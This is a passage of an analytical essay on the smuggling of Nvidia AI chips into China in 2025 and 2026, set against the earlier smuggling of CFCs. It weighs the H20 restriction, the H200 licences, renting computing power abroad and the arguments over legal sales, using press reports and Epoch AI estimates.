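This suggests that CFC smuggling faded mainly because people stopped needing CFCs and factories stopped making them, though policing affected how much gas got through and who took the risk. Smuggling came back where demand remained and another country still made the gas cheaply.

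### The H20 restriction of 2025

The first recent change in China's legal chip supply came in April 2025, when Washington restricted Nvidia's H20. Washington reversed the decision in July. The Financial Times reported that smugglers brought at least $1 billion of Nvidia chips into China in the three months after the restriction began. The newspaper relied on sales contracts, company filings and people with direct knowledge of the deals, but Reuters could not verify the finding (Singh, 2025, *Nvidia AI chips worth US$1 billion entered China despite U.S. curbs*).

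One distributor, Gate of the Era, accounted for nearly $400 million of the total, according to DIGITIMES's *Nvidia's flagship chips pour into China via gray channels*. Sellers advertised openly on social media and offered testing and after-sales support.

The $1 billion figure doesn't show that the restriction caused this trade, because there is no matching figure for the previous three months. Epoch AI converts the $1 billion into about 24,000 chips. It estimates that 280,000 chips were smuggled in 2025, or 70,000 in an average quarter, about three times as many as the Financial Times found. This comparison doesn't show a surge, though it could mean that reporters found a small part of the trade or that Epoch's estimate is too high.

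The model can't settle the question either, because it assumes that the largest sellers could handle more chips during the restriction. Nvidia's B200 also became available to smugglers at about the same time. Chinese distributors began selling it in May, which could have increased sales even if the H20 had stayed legal.

The value of the lost H20 sales gives a sense of how much smugglers replaced. TrendForce (2025) relays a report that Nvidia's $4.5 billion of unsold H20s would have met Chinese demand for a quarter. The smuggled chips were worth less than a quarter of that sum but supplied much more computing power for the money:

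| | Value | H100-equivalents | Cost per H100-equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| H20s imported legally, 2024 to April 2025 | Almost $18 billion | 220,000 | About $82,000 |
| Smuggled chips found by the Financial Times | $1 billion | 44,000 | About $23,000 |

The first three columns use Epoch AI's figures. At the same cost per unit, $4.5 billion of H20s would have supplied about 55,000 H100-equivalents, so the smuggled chips made up for about 80% of the lost processing power. H100-equivalents undervalue the H20, though, because they measure only calculations per second, and the H20's main strength was its fast memory. Fast memory helps more with answering users' questions than with training a model.

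The comparison also suggests why legal H20s didn't put smugglers out of business. A company training a large model could get over three times as much processing power for its money on the black market, even after paying the smuggler's mark-up.

Prices give little sign that the restriction made H20s scarce. A distributor quoted 1.25 million yuan for an H20 server on 15 July, almost the same as in early March, according to TrendForce. But this was one seller's quote, and it came after the news that sales would resume, so the price could have risen in May or June and fallen again.

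Accounts of what happened after the reversal also differ. Epoch AI says it seemed to reduce demand for smuggled chips at first, while DIGITIMES reported that demand for the B200, H100 and H200 remained strong. Both could be true if H20 buyers left the black market and buyers of better chips stayed. Beijing then restricted H20 imports, so the legal supply never fully returned and its effect on smuggling was never properly tested.

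### Licences for the H200

The second change was potentially much larger. From December 2025 to May 2026, US officials approved the sale of 879,000 Nvidia H200s and AMD MI325Xs to Chinese companies, out of 3.4 million that companies had asked to ship, according to Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China*. An H200 has the same processing power as an H100, so the approved chips would have supplied more computing power than Epoch's median estimate of the total smuggled into China by the end of 2025.

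Few of them arrived:

- **February 2026:** Nvidia had not sold any H200s to China, an official told Congress, according to Bloomberg Government's *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says* (2026).
- **May:** About ten companies had permission to buy, but none had received any chips.
- **July:** "Very few" had shipped, according to testimony by Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, in the South China Morning Post.
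- **August:** China let in the first deliveries. Most of each company's allowance had to stay outside the mainland, according to James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*.
- **November:** Several large internet companies had received about 10,000 H200s each, while about 600,000 were waiting in Hong Kong, according to Reuters' sources in CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*.

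On 17 November Nvidia said, without giving a reason, that it had stopped shipping licensed chips of this generation to China. It sold $2.4 billion of them in the quarter to 25 October, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China*.

Sales of $2.4 billion are hard to reconcile with a stock of 600,000 chips in Hong Kong. At about $30,000 per chip, the average in the Chinese university contracts, $2.4 billion would buy only 80,000 chips, and 600,000 would cost $18 billion. Nvidia may not yet have counted many of the chips as sold, or the sources may have overstated the stock. Deliveries of about 10,000 chips to each of several companies fit better with a total of 80,000 than with 600,000.

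Beijing caused much of the delay. CNA, citing The Information, reports that Chinese officials told companies in July they could buy limited numbers of H200s to train models, but wanted them to run finished models on Chinese processors. Total approvals might be below 200,000 chips, less than a quarter of what Washington had allowed.

Grey-market prices rose throughout. By the end of October, mainland sellers were asking more than 6 million yuan ($900,000) for an eight-chip H200 server, about three times the price a year earlier. The increase shows only that licences don't lower prices when the chips don't arrive, though opponents of licensing might take it as proof that legal sales don't undercut smugglers. The evidence for that claim would have been much stronger if Beijing had released the 600,000 chips in Hong Kong and prices had still risen.

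The delay also created a new kind of contraband. CNA reported that small quantities of H200s had reached the mainland through intermediaries and indirect routes. A trader who takes a licensed H200 from Hong Kong to Shenzhen without Beijing's approval may be evading a Chinese import limit. Chinese customs has a reason to look for these chips, as American customs did for CFCs, but only while Beijing wants to protect its own chip makers.

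The United States also charges a 25% tariff, which it collects by requiring the chips to pass through the country on their way to China. Like the CFC tax, the tariff raises the price of legal goods but not smuggled ones, though it is much smaller. A $30,000 chip would cost $37,500 with the tariff, still less than the $45,000 a smuggler would charge at the lowest usual mark-up of 2025.

### Renting computing power abroad

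Until November 2026, Chinese companies could usually rent chips abroad lawfully, without paying a smuggler or risking the loss of a shipment.

Renting seems to have been a larger source of computing power than smuggling. The investment bank Jefferies forecast that the November rule could cut Nvidia's data centre revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion in the following year, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026). Epoch's median estimate of smuggling in 2025, 480,000 H100-equivalents, would be worth about $11 billion at the black-market cost of $23,000 each. The years differ and the Jefferies figure is a forecast of lost sales, so the two figures can be compared only by order of magnitude. Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the rule would not reduce total revenue, because other customers were waiting for the same chips.

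Despite this legal alternative, Epoch estimates that the computing power smuggled into China tripled between 2024 and 2025. Some buyers can't easily use a foreign data centre. A military research institute is unlikely to send its data to Malaysia, and a company that serves Chinese users may want its servers near them. Others may have wanted more computing power than they could rent. Smuggling might have grown even faster without the rental market, but this is hard to test because there is no comparable country where renting was banned.

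The November rule should eventually provide a test, because buyers who lose access to rented chips may turn to smugglers. Most of the increase in server prices came before the rule. Asking prices for Blackwell servers rose from just over 8 million yuan in June to more than 20 million by the end of October, and B300 servers cost about 22 million after the rule. Traders may have expected the rule, but other shortages probably explain more of the rise.

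Later data will also be hard to interpret. Nvidia announced the end of its H200 shipments one day after the US issued the rule, and China was still holding back imports. If smuggling increases in 2027, any of these could be the cause.

### What legal sales would have to replace

Supporters of legal sales make two main arguments. One is that a company with a lawful supplier has no reason to pay a smuggler. The other, made by Jensen Huang, is that restrictions strengthen Chinese chip makers. The Korea Times reports that he also says selling to China would keep customers there dependent on American technology. Kessler also defended the H200 decision as a way to strengthen the American technology industry.

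Opponents object that the sales supply what the controls were meant to withhold. Matt Pottinger, a former deputy national security adviser, told Congress that H200 sales would "supercharge" China's military modernisation, according to The Star's *Trump administration faces backlash over Nvidia H200 AI chip sales to China* (2026). The approvals included 272,000 chips, 31% of the total, for Tencent, Alibaba, Baidu and BYD, which are all on a Pentagon list of firms with alleged ties to the Chinese military.

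The two sides are partly arguing about different outcomes. Legal sales can reduce smuggling and still increase the computing power in China:

change in computing power = legal sales − smuggled chips replaced − Chinese chips replaced

If all 879,000 approved chips had arrived in one year and completely replaced smuggling at its estimated 2025 rate of 480,000 H100-equivalents, China would still have gained about 400,000. Its total supply would have stayed the same only if its companies had also bought that many fewer chips from Huawei and its domestic rivals, which would have been a large share of their market.

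Huang argues that American chips would replace Chinese ones, and that the benefit would grow over time because Chinese chip makers would have less money to improve their products. The economic argument is reasonable, but it depends on Beijing allowing the sales. Beijing restricted the H20 in 2025 and the H200 in 2026 after Washington had approved their sale, and it reserved some of the work for Chinese processors. If Beijing lets in American chips only where Chinese ones are inadequate, the imports will add to domestic production more than they replace it.

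The critics' prediction is also largely untested, since most of the approved chips hadn't reached the mainland by November. But 10,000 H200s are enough to train a large AI model, so even the small deliveries matter. If a government mainly wants to limit China's computing power, allowing legal sales of chips this strong to reduce smuggling seems to undermine that aim. Legal sales make more sense if it wants to keep control of the market, collect revenue or know who owns the chips.

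### Paying producers to stop and users to switch

The Multilateral Fund could afford to close China's CFC industry because the gas was cheap. China's 1996 output of 44,000 tonnes was worth about $88 million at $2 per kg, so the fund's $150 million was less than two years of sales. The same amount would buy fewer than 280 AI servers at the price in the Taiwanese case. On the Jefferies forecast, compensating Nvidia for the sales at risk from the November rule alone would cost several hundred times as much each year.

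Cost is an obstacle to paying chipmakers to stop production, but a larger one is that governments don't share the goal of ending it. Governments wanted the world to stop making CFCs, and China accepted an end date. The US government doesn't want Nvidia to stop making AI chips, because American companies are Nvidia's main customers. China would have no reason to accept a payment to close Huawei's production while it is trying to expand that production.

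Paying users to give up smuggled chips would be even harder. A subsidy could persuade a refrigerator owner to switch to another gas. But any substitute good enough to end a Chinese AI company's interest in smuggled chips would, as with Huawei's chips, also give it much of the computing power the controls are supposed to deny.

Weaker chips come closest to an exception. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent have ordered more than 3 million of Nvidia's RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, which comply with the export rules, for over $35 billion, according to the Reuters report on CNA. Chips like these may take customers from smugglers if the buyers only need to run finished models. But the H200's price rose sharply in the same months, so many buyers evidently wanted something better. Three million weaker chips also provide a great deal of computing power.

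Demand for AI chips is also moving in the opposite direction from demand for CFCs. Once manufacturers had stopped building machines that used CFC-12, demand for it fell with every old car or refrigerator that was scrapped. Companies usually replace old AI servers with more powerful ones, and Chinese companies want many more servers than they have.
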